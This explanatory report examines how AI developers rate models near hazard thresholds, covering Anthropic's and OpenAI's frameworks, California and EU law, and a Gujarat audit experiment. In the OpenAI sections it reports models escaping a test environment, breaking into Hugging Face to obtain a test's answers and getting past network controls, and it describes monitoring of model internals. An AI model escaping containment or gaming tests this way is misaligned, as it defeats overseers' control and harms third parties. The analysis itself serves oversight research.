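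Anthropic must publish a new risk analysis within 30 days if a model it is using internally poses much greater risks than those it has already analyzed in public. But the 30 days begin when the company determines that the risks are much greater, so taking longer to decide postpones the deadline.

OpenAI has proposed a stricter default for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. At the time, OpenAI was still writing the framework for this.

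As models get closer to a threshold, test results become less conclusive and developers rely more on their staff's judgment. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it had needed assessments that were "more subjective than we would like" to rule out that one model had reached its research threshold, and it published an additional risk report so as not to rely on them alone. Greater reliance on judgment leaves more room for the kind of bias that researchers found in auditors and forensic experts.

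### Who decides

At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. The report needs approval from both only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway.

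OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews whether the safeguards are good enough and can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision to the company's leadership, which can therefore overrule the group. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that the Financial Times described the team responsible for the underlying work as disbanded in July 2026, and that OpenAI says the team still exists.

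Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that most companies don't make clear who has the final say or a veto. Of the twelve companies they studied, only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in detail. Three others mentioned a similar role, and the rest, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, did not.

In the two companies whose procedures are clearest, the people who make the final decision are also responsible for sales and for keeping up with competitors. In 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts from government, business, universities and civil society about this problem for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part, and about 118 answered the questions on the difficulties of setting and applying thresholds. Participants generally agreed that AI companies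 may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below risk thresholds. They also thought that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that companies shouldn't set thresholds alone. The survey shows that many informed people find the incentive plausible, but it doesn't show that any company has acted on it.

### What a higher level costs

Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A Critical rating can therefore slow a project down long before it brings in any revenue.

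One expense of a higher level is protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's filters. Under the controls Anthropic listed in its plans for its third safety level, ASL-3, employees need a stated reason and a colleague's approval to access the weights, and can install only approved software. The plans also include searching offices for listening devices and planting fake weights to catch intruders. Anthropic doesn't say how much these measures cost. Much of the burden is probably researchers' lost time, which would be hard to measure.

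OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) puts the extra computing for monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, meaning the compute used to run the model rather than train it. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every word or piece of a word it produces, and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. If OpenAI spends $10 million on running a model in a monitored project, monitoring adds about $2 million, though the company says the share varies a lot between projects.

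The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* overstates the monitoring overhead by describing it as a fifth of OpenAI's computing. The overhead is a fifth of monitored inference, so if that made up 30% of OpenAI's computing, the overhead would be 6% of the total. Only part of this overhead results from a higher rating. OpenAI requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model with software tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. It introduced this rule after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. It extended monitoring to every use of a newer model, Astra, with such tools because it found that Astra might be at Critical for cybersecurity.

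Filters use computing power and also drive away customers. Suppose users send a million questions about biology in a day, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless questions will block about 5,000 of them. Anthropic can exempt trusted users, such as researchers, but it has to vet them first. Neither company's policy gives the number of legitimate requests the filters refuse.

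A restricted release loses sales for as long as the restriction lasts, and delayed training pushes back every later product. In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and had put its largest planned run on hold. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports a further 11-day stop after a model in training got past network controls on 20 September. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company said the September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Security incidents caused much of the delay, so these figures don't measure the cost of a rating by itself.

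### When a higher level obliges less

Anthropic has reduced its obligations at some of its higher levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The version from February 2026 separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company can't commit to taking the industry-wide measures on its own. For the most capable models, it promises to delay mainly when it has a clear lead or when all its competitors have strong safety measures.

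The company's reason is that the world may be less safe if careful developers stop and careless ones continue. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, adds that the company had always kept the right to revise its commitments. In terms of the dam example, the change lowers K, the cost of declaring the higher level, so Anthropic has less to gain from under-rating a model. But a higher rating also protects people less if it no longer leads to a pause.

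### California's law and vague promises

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) turns some of these promises into legal duties. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that explains how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state doesn't choose the thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

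Legally enforcing AI companies' safety promises may reward vague wording. Suppose one company promises not to release any model that scores above 60% on a named test until outside experts have spent 200 hours failing to break its filters. Another promises appropriate safeguards for any model it judges to pose a severe risk. Officials could check the first promise against test scores and time sheets. To prove that the second company had broken its promise, they would have to show that its judgment was dishonest or unreasonable, so the company with the clearer promise runs the greater legal risk.

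Frameworks were already vague before the law could have had much effect. Stelling and colleagues, mostly at the research organization SaferAI, scored the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would get 54%, so better frameworks were possible at the time. But the scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest.

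Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the documents they publish to comply with the law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, and said its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also covers SB 53 in a separate document. This separation may encourage voluntary promises, since a company that expected a fine for missing an ambitious goal might not announce one. It also means the thresholds the public hears most about may not be the ones the state can enforce.

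A $1 million fine is small next to some of the costs of a higher hazard rating. If a two-week delay would lose a company $100 million in sales, a fine it was sure to receive would offset only 1% of what it saved by avoiding the delay. Lawsuits may matter more than fines. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

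### The EU's compute threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the threshold, while training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over.

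A developer has little room to understate its training compute, because large-scale training leaves records of chips, electricity and payments. But it can stop training just short of a compute threshold. Participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues disagreed about how useful these thresholds are. Some liked that they are easy to measure and verify, while others said that companies can game them and that they quickly become ineffective. But participants widely agreed that compute alone shouldn't determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

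Compute is a poor measure of danger because two models trained with the same amount of it can have very different abilities. OpenAI notes that advances in reasoning sometimes let it improve a model without a major new training run. The compute threshold is therefore better for choosing which models to examine closely than for rating how dangerous they are.

For closer assessment of a model, the EU again relies on scales that the companies write. Its code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires them to define risk levels by what a model can do. The levels must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. This gives companies less room for vague wording than California's law does, though they still choose the measurements.

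In late 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers share capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, a simple measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

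## What AI companies did as models neared their thresholds

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have several times had to decide whether a model had reached a level that carries costly obligations. Outsiders can see what each company announced and when, but not how its staff privately judged the evidence, so none of these episodes is a clear case of under-rating. In some, the company assigned the higher level as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached it. In others, the company redefined the threshold, and several remain undecided.

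| Date | Company and level | What the company did | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, ASL-3 | Narrowed the security standard days before first applying it | Threshold redefinition |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, ASL-3 | Applied the level to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed it | Precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, High for cybersecurity | Assigned the level to GPT-5.3-Codex without proof | Precaution |
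| February 2026 | OpenAI, High for cybersecurity | Left out safeguards that critics said the level required | Undecided |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, research automation | Rated Claude Opus 4.6 below the threshold, with doubts | Undecided |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, whole policy | Removed that threshold and the implied promise to pause | Threshold redefinition |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, Critical for cybersecurity | Did not say whether the models that broke into Hugging Face met it | Undecided |
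| August to September 2026 | OpenAI, Critical for cybersecurity | Treated Astra as possibly Critical, then assigned the level | Precaution |
| From August 2026 | OpenAI, whole framework | Began rewriting it | Undecided |

### Anthropic's security standard and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's third safety level, ASL-3, includes filters and monitoring meant to stop users from getting a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also includes a security standard meant to stop thieves from copying the model's weights. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote about which thieves the standard did not have to stop. The footnote had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic described this as a minor revision. Eight days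 later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

Anthropic argued that stolen weights add little to the main danger at this level, that of amateurs getting help to make a weapon. Critics replied that thieves might want the weights for other reasons, and that the weights could then spread widely. They also objected that outsiders didn't know how many employees counted as sophisticated insiders. If the term covered everyone who worked on systems that process the weights, it could include much of the technical staff. The critics suspected from the timing that Anthropic could not meet the old standard and had lowered it to avoid breaking its own policy. Anthropic may instead have had temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep.

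Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, gives the suspicion some support in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He recalls that colleagues disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it should prevent even skilled engineers with authorized access to the weights from stealing them, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met even without some of its more demanding new controls. The footnote settled the disagreement in favor of the standard Anthropic could meet. This was a threshold redefinition because ASL-3 now required less, though the stricter reading may never have been practical.

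Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the higher rating, ASL-3, although it had not established that the model needed it, and said it was erring on the side of caution. The decision was only partly voluntary, because Anthropic's policy required the higher level unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. But Anthropic had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, and its staff could have tried to make the same case for Opus 4.

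The level was burdensome to meet. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, so the limit gives the company more time to notice a theft. At one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte would take more than 11 days. Anthropic also had to run the filters, separate AI systems called classifiers that check both questions and answers.

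Nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The precaution may have been unnecessary, but the rating was reasonable given the evidence available in May 2025.

The two decisions that month may be connected. In the dam model, a rater is more willing to declare the higher level when doing so is less burdensome. If Anthropic had needed to protect Claude Opus 4's weights from its own engineers before release, its staff would have had a stronger reason to argue that the model was below the threshold.

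### The research threshold that disappeared

Anthropic's next difficult rating concerned models that could automate AI research. From March 2025, its policy had two thresholds for this. A model reached the first if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the second if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. At the first threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing dangers from a model with harmful goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them.

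On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had rated Claude Opus 4.6 below the first threshold. The rating relied on unusually subjective assessments. An accompanying report covered the risk that the model might commit sabotage. Anthropic had promised such reports when it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5.

Anthropic had moved Claude Opus 4 up a level because it could not rule out the higher one. With Claude Opus 4.6, it thought it could still rule the threshold out, but only by relying heavily on its staff's judgment. Outsiders cannot tell whether that judgment was right, so they cannot tell whether the model was under-rated. The sabotage report makes under-rating somewhat less likely, because it covered part of what an affirmative case would have required, so keeping the lower rating spared Anthropic less work.

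Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the first threshold, so Anthropic no longer had to rule out the one that was giving it trouble. GovAI explains that a single threshold replaced both, based on whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic had previously used this measure for the second, higher threshold, so the new threshold was harder to reach than the first had been. Anthropic also stopped promising an affirmative case, though it recommends that the whole industry produce a "strong argument" at this threshold, and its own Risk Reports may cover some of the same ground.

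This is the clearest threshold redefinition among the AI cases. The timing gives grounds for suspicion, as it did with Beijing's red alerts, but Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the new policy since February 2025, a year before the announcement about Claude Opus 4.6. The changes were also mixed, since Anthropic added a category for models that could manipulate the training of their successors and kept its existing safeguards, but dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks.

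### Karnofsky's case for lighter obligations

Version 3.0 also removed the implied promise to pause. Anthropic's public reasons were partly about competition, but Karnofsky also thinks the old obligations were so burdensome that they discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold.

Karnofsky was most concerned about two thresholds that Anthropic had not yet reached, one for help with advanced weapons and the other for dramatically faster AI research. The old policy was vague about what these would require, but people generally understood that Anthropic would have to protect its model weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach these capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's work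 so much that the effect would be similar.

A declaration would therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and Karnofsky thought it would do the public little good because of what he calls the "grey zone". This is the period when a company can no longer make a good case that a model's risk is low but can't yet convince others that it is high. Claude Opus 4 had been in the grey zone for nine months. Karnofsky expected that a company pausing alone then would look alarmist and encourage its competitors, without persuading governments to act.

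As a result, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards would be strong enough in time. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions because of it. When a commenter on his post treated the pressure as a failure of governance, he replied that he meant psychological pressure, like the kind people feel when they don't want to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives.

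This is unusually direct testimony from someone close to the rating process. Karnofsky had a reason to emphasize it, since it supported a change he had wanted for a year, but he also had a reason to keep quiet, since it gave critics grounds to distrust Anthropic's ratings. His claim that Anthropic resisted the pressure is weaker evidence, because people in the experiments on auditors and company valuations often didn't notice how much an incentive had affected them.

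Under the new policy, a Risk Report only has to describe the current level of risk, not show that Anthropic has met a standard. Karnofsky expects staff to find it easier to be honest when a worrying conclusion no longer brings severe consequences for the company.

He also argues that obligations work best when they are ambitious but achievable. ASL-3 required filters that are hard to bypass, and many departments had to cooperate to build and maintain them. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without something like its policy. By contrast, staff had no realistic plan for meeting the next level's security standard, so the obligation gave them a reason to avoid the rating without helping them improve security.

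### What the obligation protected

One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* agreed with Karnofsky that the threat of a pause tempts a company to misrepresent its models, but saw this as a reason to doubt that the company can govern itself. Removing the pause makes honesty easier, but it also leaves Anthropic free to release models that really are unsafe. The commenter added that commercial pressure will keep growing as models become more powerful, and that it is reckless to give up thresholds because risk is hard to measure. Karnofsky disagreed that stricter promises are necessarily safer, and said that the new policy puts Anthropic in a better position to reduce risk worldwide.

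Suppose, using invented figures, that declaring a higher hazard level would require a company to pause at a cost of $2 billion, and that it would lose $4 billion if it stayed at the lower level and a disaster followed. The company gains from declaring the higher level only if it thinks the chance of disaster is above 50%. If the higher level instead required lighter safeguards that cost $200 million and prevented one fifth of the harm, they would save the company a fifth of $4 billion, or $800 million, if the model were dangerous. Declaring the higher level would then be worthwhile if the chance of disaster were above 25%.

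| Chance of disaster | Harm prevented if the higher level requires a pause | Harm prevented if it requires lighter safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | None, because the company doesn't declare | None, because the company doesn't declare |
| 30% | None, because the company doesn't declare | One fifth |
| 60% | All | One fifth |

Karnofsky is right at 30% that the lighter rule produces a more honest rating and protects people better, but the commenter is right at 60%, because the stricter rule would have prevented the whole disaster. The comparison leaves out some benefits of an honest rating, such as the chance that governments or other companies will act on it.

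The example assumes that the company would actually pause. If it would change its policy instead, the stricter rule protects nobody. Karnofsky doubted that any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. The researchers at GovAI were less worried about the loss of the promise than they might have been, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. The promise had also been conditional, because an escape clause let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. The researchers first reacted negatively to the whole policy but came to see it more favorably, mainly because they valued the openness of the new Risk Reports and of the Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. They still worried that other companies would weaken their promises without publishing similar documents.

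Some people had relied on the old promise. Another commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the policy had clearly stated when the company would pause. He regarded that as separate from whether Anthropic might later change the policy. But a promise that a company can withdraw shortly before it becomes hard to keep gives outsiders little protection, even if the company's reasons are sincere.

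### OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gave a coding model the company's first High rating for cybersecurity. A model qualifies as High if it removes an existing obstacle to large-scale cyberattacks by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important security flaws. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but assigned the rating because the model was the first to pass all three of the company's early-warning tests.

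OpenAI could have argued for a lower rating, since it considers passing these tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. One test uses artificial puzzles, another covers only web applications, and the third simulates a network without the defenders who might catch an attacker. Some of the company's testing choices made a low rating less likely. On the puzzles, it measured whether the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. It also counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that refusals don't make the model appear less capable than it is.

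GPT-5.3-Codex differed little from the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, on some tests. The two did equally well on the puzzles. On the web applications, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 90% of the time and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap was about three successes out of 102 attempts. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model was not consistent enough. The models may have differed more on the simulated network, but the web results alone would not have justified rating them at different levels.

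OpenAI and the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, disagreed about what GPT-5.3-Codex's new rating required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against the model's own misbehavior, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model with High cyber abilities could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report it released with the model.

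Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, thought the original wording was clear. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The Midas Project also doubted that OpenAI could show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already had the top results in international tests of autonomous work. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgment.

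OpenAI seems to have used two standards of proof for the same model. It assigned the High rating because it could not rule out dangerous cyber abilities, but it left out the additional safeguards because the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy, although its tests for that were indirect too. It might have needed the safeguards if it had also had to rule out autonomy. This is consistent with a company accepting a higher rating while limiting the obligations that come with it, but also with a badly worded rule that OpenAI had always intended to apply narrowly. If OpenAI is right about the original meaning, it merely clarified the rule, but if Calvin is right, it either broke the rule or changed it.

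### The models that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. Several outside experts then said that the models appeared to have reached Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models …*).

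A model can reach Critical for cybersecurity in two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading put the models over the threshold. The models had worked independently over a weekend, tried different approaches and combined several unknown flaws. But he acknowledged that OpenAI could dispute this, because the flaws might not have included the most severe kind, such as flaws that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

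The second route to Critical seems to fit the attack better than the first, since a single breach cannot show that a model could defeat many systems. OpenAI could still argue that the strategy was not new or that the target was not defended well enough. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this attack didn't meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold works.

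A Critical rating would have committed OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards suitable for that level. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had reached Critical, and said it would publish a technical report after a review. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) confirmed that the company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, but gave no rating for the unreleased model that took part in the attack.

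OpenAI's evidence before the attack may well have supported a High rating for both models. If OpenAI under-rated them, it more likely did so afterwards, when it had strong new evidence but did not publicly raise either rating. But OpenAI says that immediately after the incident, it stopped running its most capable models in research systems for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited form of code execution, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. These restrictions provided some of the protection that a Critical rating was meant to bring, so OpenAI avoided less of the burden by keeping the lower rating than it otherwise would have.

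### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI moved faster with its next model, Astra. After several days of tests and expert assessments, it decided on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. It extended its monitoring and immediately began applying stricter controls, including isolated test environments and better protection of the weights. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

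Work that met the requirements could continue during the pause. On 18 August, when OpenAI also announced the two-week pause in training its other models, a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting. The company was moving safety research to the new systems first. It had also shifted the burden of proof to staff when its monitors detect a likely violation of an important security boundary. Staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm, and are otherwise expected to pause the activity.

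On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that, after further tests, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. The company took 25 days to go from suspecting that level to assigning it. In many of the earlier cases, such a delay postponed the obligation, but OpenAI had introduced stricter controls from the beginning, so it gained much less by waiting for better evidence.

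Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development depends on how one reads the promise. It had to halt only until it had specified suitable safeguards, which it could do by writing new standards. It could also argue that the obligation did not apply until September, when it formally assigned the level. A stricter reader might say that OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August. But OpenAI assigned the level before any outside body required it to, which is good evidence that a costly obligation does not always keep a rating down.

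The Hugging Face breach had made this declaration easier. Journalists and outside experts were already asking why OpenAI had not used its highest level, so a low rating for an even more capable model would have been hard to defend. In the dam model, the breach raised H, the company's loss if it stayed at the lower level and the danger proved real. It probably also reduced K, because OpenAI was already paying for new security and had interrupted its research. The Astra rating is therefore weaker evidence of what the company would have done without the breach.

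### The rewriting of OpenAI's framework

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would change its Preparedness Framework, less than two weeks after saying that a model might have reached its highest cyber level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite. OpenAI said the framework needed to cover training as well as release, and to reflect what future models will be able to do. The existing framework covered development only for Critical models.

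By 18 November, OpenAI had put parts of a new system into practice, apparently without publishing a new framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to customers, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of the company's security systems. It also said that it had held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

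So far these changes make the obligations stricter, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a company trying to escape a burdensome level. They also apply to all of OpenAI's most advanced models, so the company gains less by giving one of them a lower rating. But the standard in the new reviews is whether the protections as a whole are sufficient, which leaves a lot to the company's judgment. And OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions.

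The final text of the new framework could still raise or lower the thresholds. An existing clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. These conditions make a quiet change harder, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Until the framework is published, no one can check whether the evidence that put Astra at Critical would still put it there.

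### One score just under a limit

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, has attracted a different suspicion. According to one unconfirmed claim, an xAI model exceeded the company's limit on dishonest answers in a test, and a later model scored 49%, just under it. This resembles bunching, but even if both figures are right, they don't establish that the company adjusted the score.

Bunching is a pattern across many values, such as the thousands of hunger assessments. A single honest score will sometimes fall just under a limit. A model that is really over the limit can also score under it by chance. Suppose the limit is 50%, the test has 1,000 questions, and a model really gives dishonest answers 51% of the time. It will still score below 50% on about a quarter of such tests. If a company ran five of them, each with new questions, at least one would probably come out below the limit.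 Publishing only that result would be misleading, but an honest company that ran the test once might publish the same number.

A company might also train a model until it barely passes the test. If the training makes the model more honest in general, the lower score is accurate, like the lower rating of a dam that its owner has strengthened. If the model only learns to recognize the test, the score is too low. To find out which happened, outsiders could test the model with new questions, check whether the company changed its method after the earlier failure, and compare scores from many versions. Without such evidence, they can't tell.

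### The value of a dangerous label

Some observers have suggested that AI companies declare their models dangerous to show how capable the models are. In the dam model, this publicity is part of B, the benefit of a high rating. If B were larger than K, the precautionary declarations would be weak evidence of the companies' caution.

The best example of this benefit is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November 2026. CNA put the rating in its headline, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI had rated the previous version, GPT-5.6 Cyber, only High. The product exists to find and exploit security flaws, so its customers want the abilities that make it dangerous. Restricting access costs OpenAI relatively little because it designed the model for specialists.

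The rating can be good advertising and still be accurate. OpenAI said its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classified as high severity. It also said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. If these figures are right, the model has impressive abilities.

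Publicity explains the other declarations less well. A company that only wanted attention could publish impressive test scores without accepting any obligations. Anthropic added security controls that its staff found burdensome and filters that sometimes annoy paying customers. OpenAI said its stricter security had come at great cost and delayed its research, though some of its costs came from the Hugging Face breach and would have arisen even without a higher rating. Neither company has published figures that would let outsiders compare these costs with the value of the publicity.

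The companies' readiness may better explain which levels they declared. Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it applied the level. OpenAI had cyber safeguards to release with GPT-5.3-Codex, and was already rebuilding its security when it announced that Astra might be Critical. In contrast, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause when it saw no practical way to meet the next security standard, and OpenAI interpreted its framework narrowly when a broader reading would have required additional safeguards for a model it had already released.

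This pattern fits the incentive, since companies accepted higher levels when they could meet the obligations and tended to narrow or remove obligations they could not easily meet. There are too few episodes to be confident, and a careful company would also prepare safeguards for the levels it expected to reach soon. The declarations are evidence of caution in cases where caution was feasible, but they don't show how either company would rate a model if an honest rating required it to stop for a year.

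## Ways to reduce the pressure and how well they work

In the dam model, K is the cost of declaring the higher level, and H is the rater's loss if it stays at the lower level and the danger is real. The rater gains from under-rating when K is large compared with H, so a government that wants honest ratings can try to raise H or lower K. It can also give the job to a rater who faces different costs, leave the rater less discretion, or detach the obligation from the rating. The best evidence is on changing the rater's position and comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

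### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and air emissions, and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees, about $480, for an audit that usually cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly. Some auditors were probably inventing readings.

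The researchers worked with the regulator and took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
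- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at a sample of those plants, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both sets of rules. The table gives the share of readings for particles in chimney smoke that fell just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

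| | Auditors' readings | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while repeat checks found that 59% did. Accurate readings can also cluster just below the limit if plants clean up only enough to comply, but then the readings from the repeat checks would have clustered there too.

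Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

### What happened to emissions

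About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, which helps to explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was at over ten times the limit.

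The researchers could not test each part of the reform separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant that can still choose its auditor can get around a flat fee by paying the auditor on the side, and random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

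Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the repeat checks might start colluding with the auditors.

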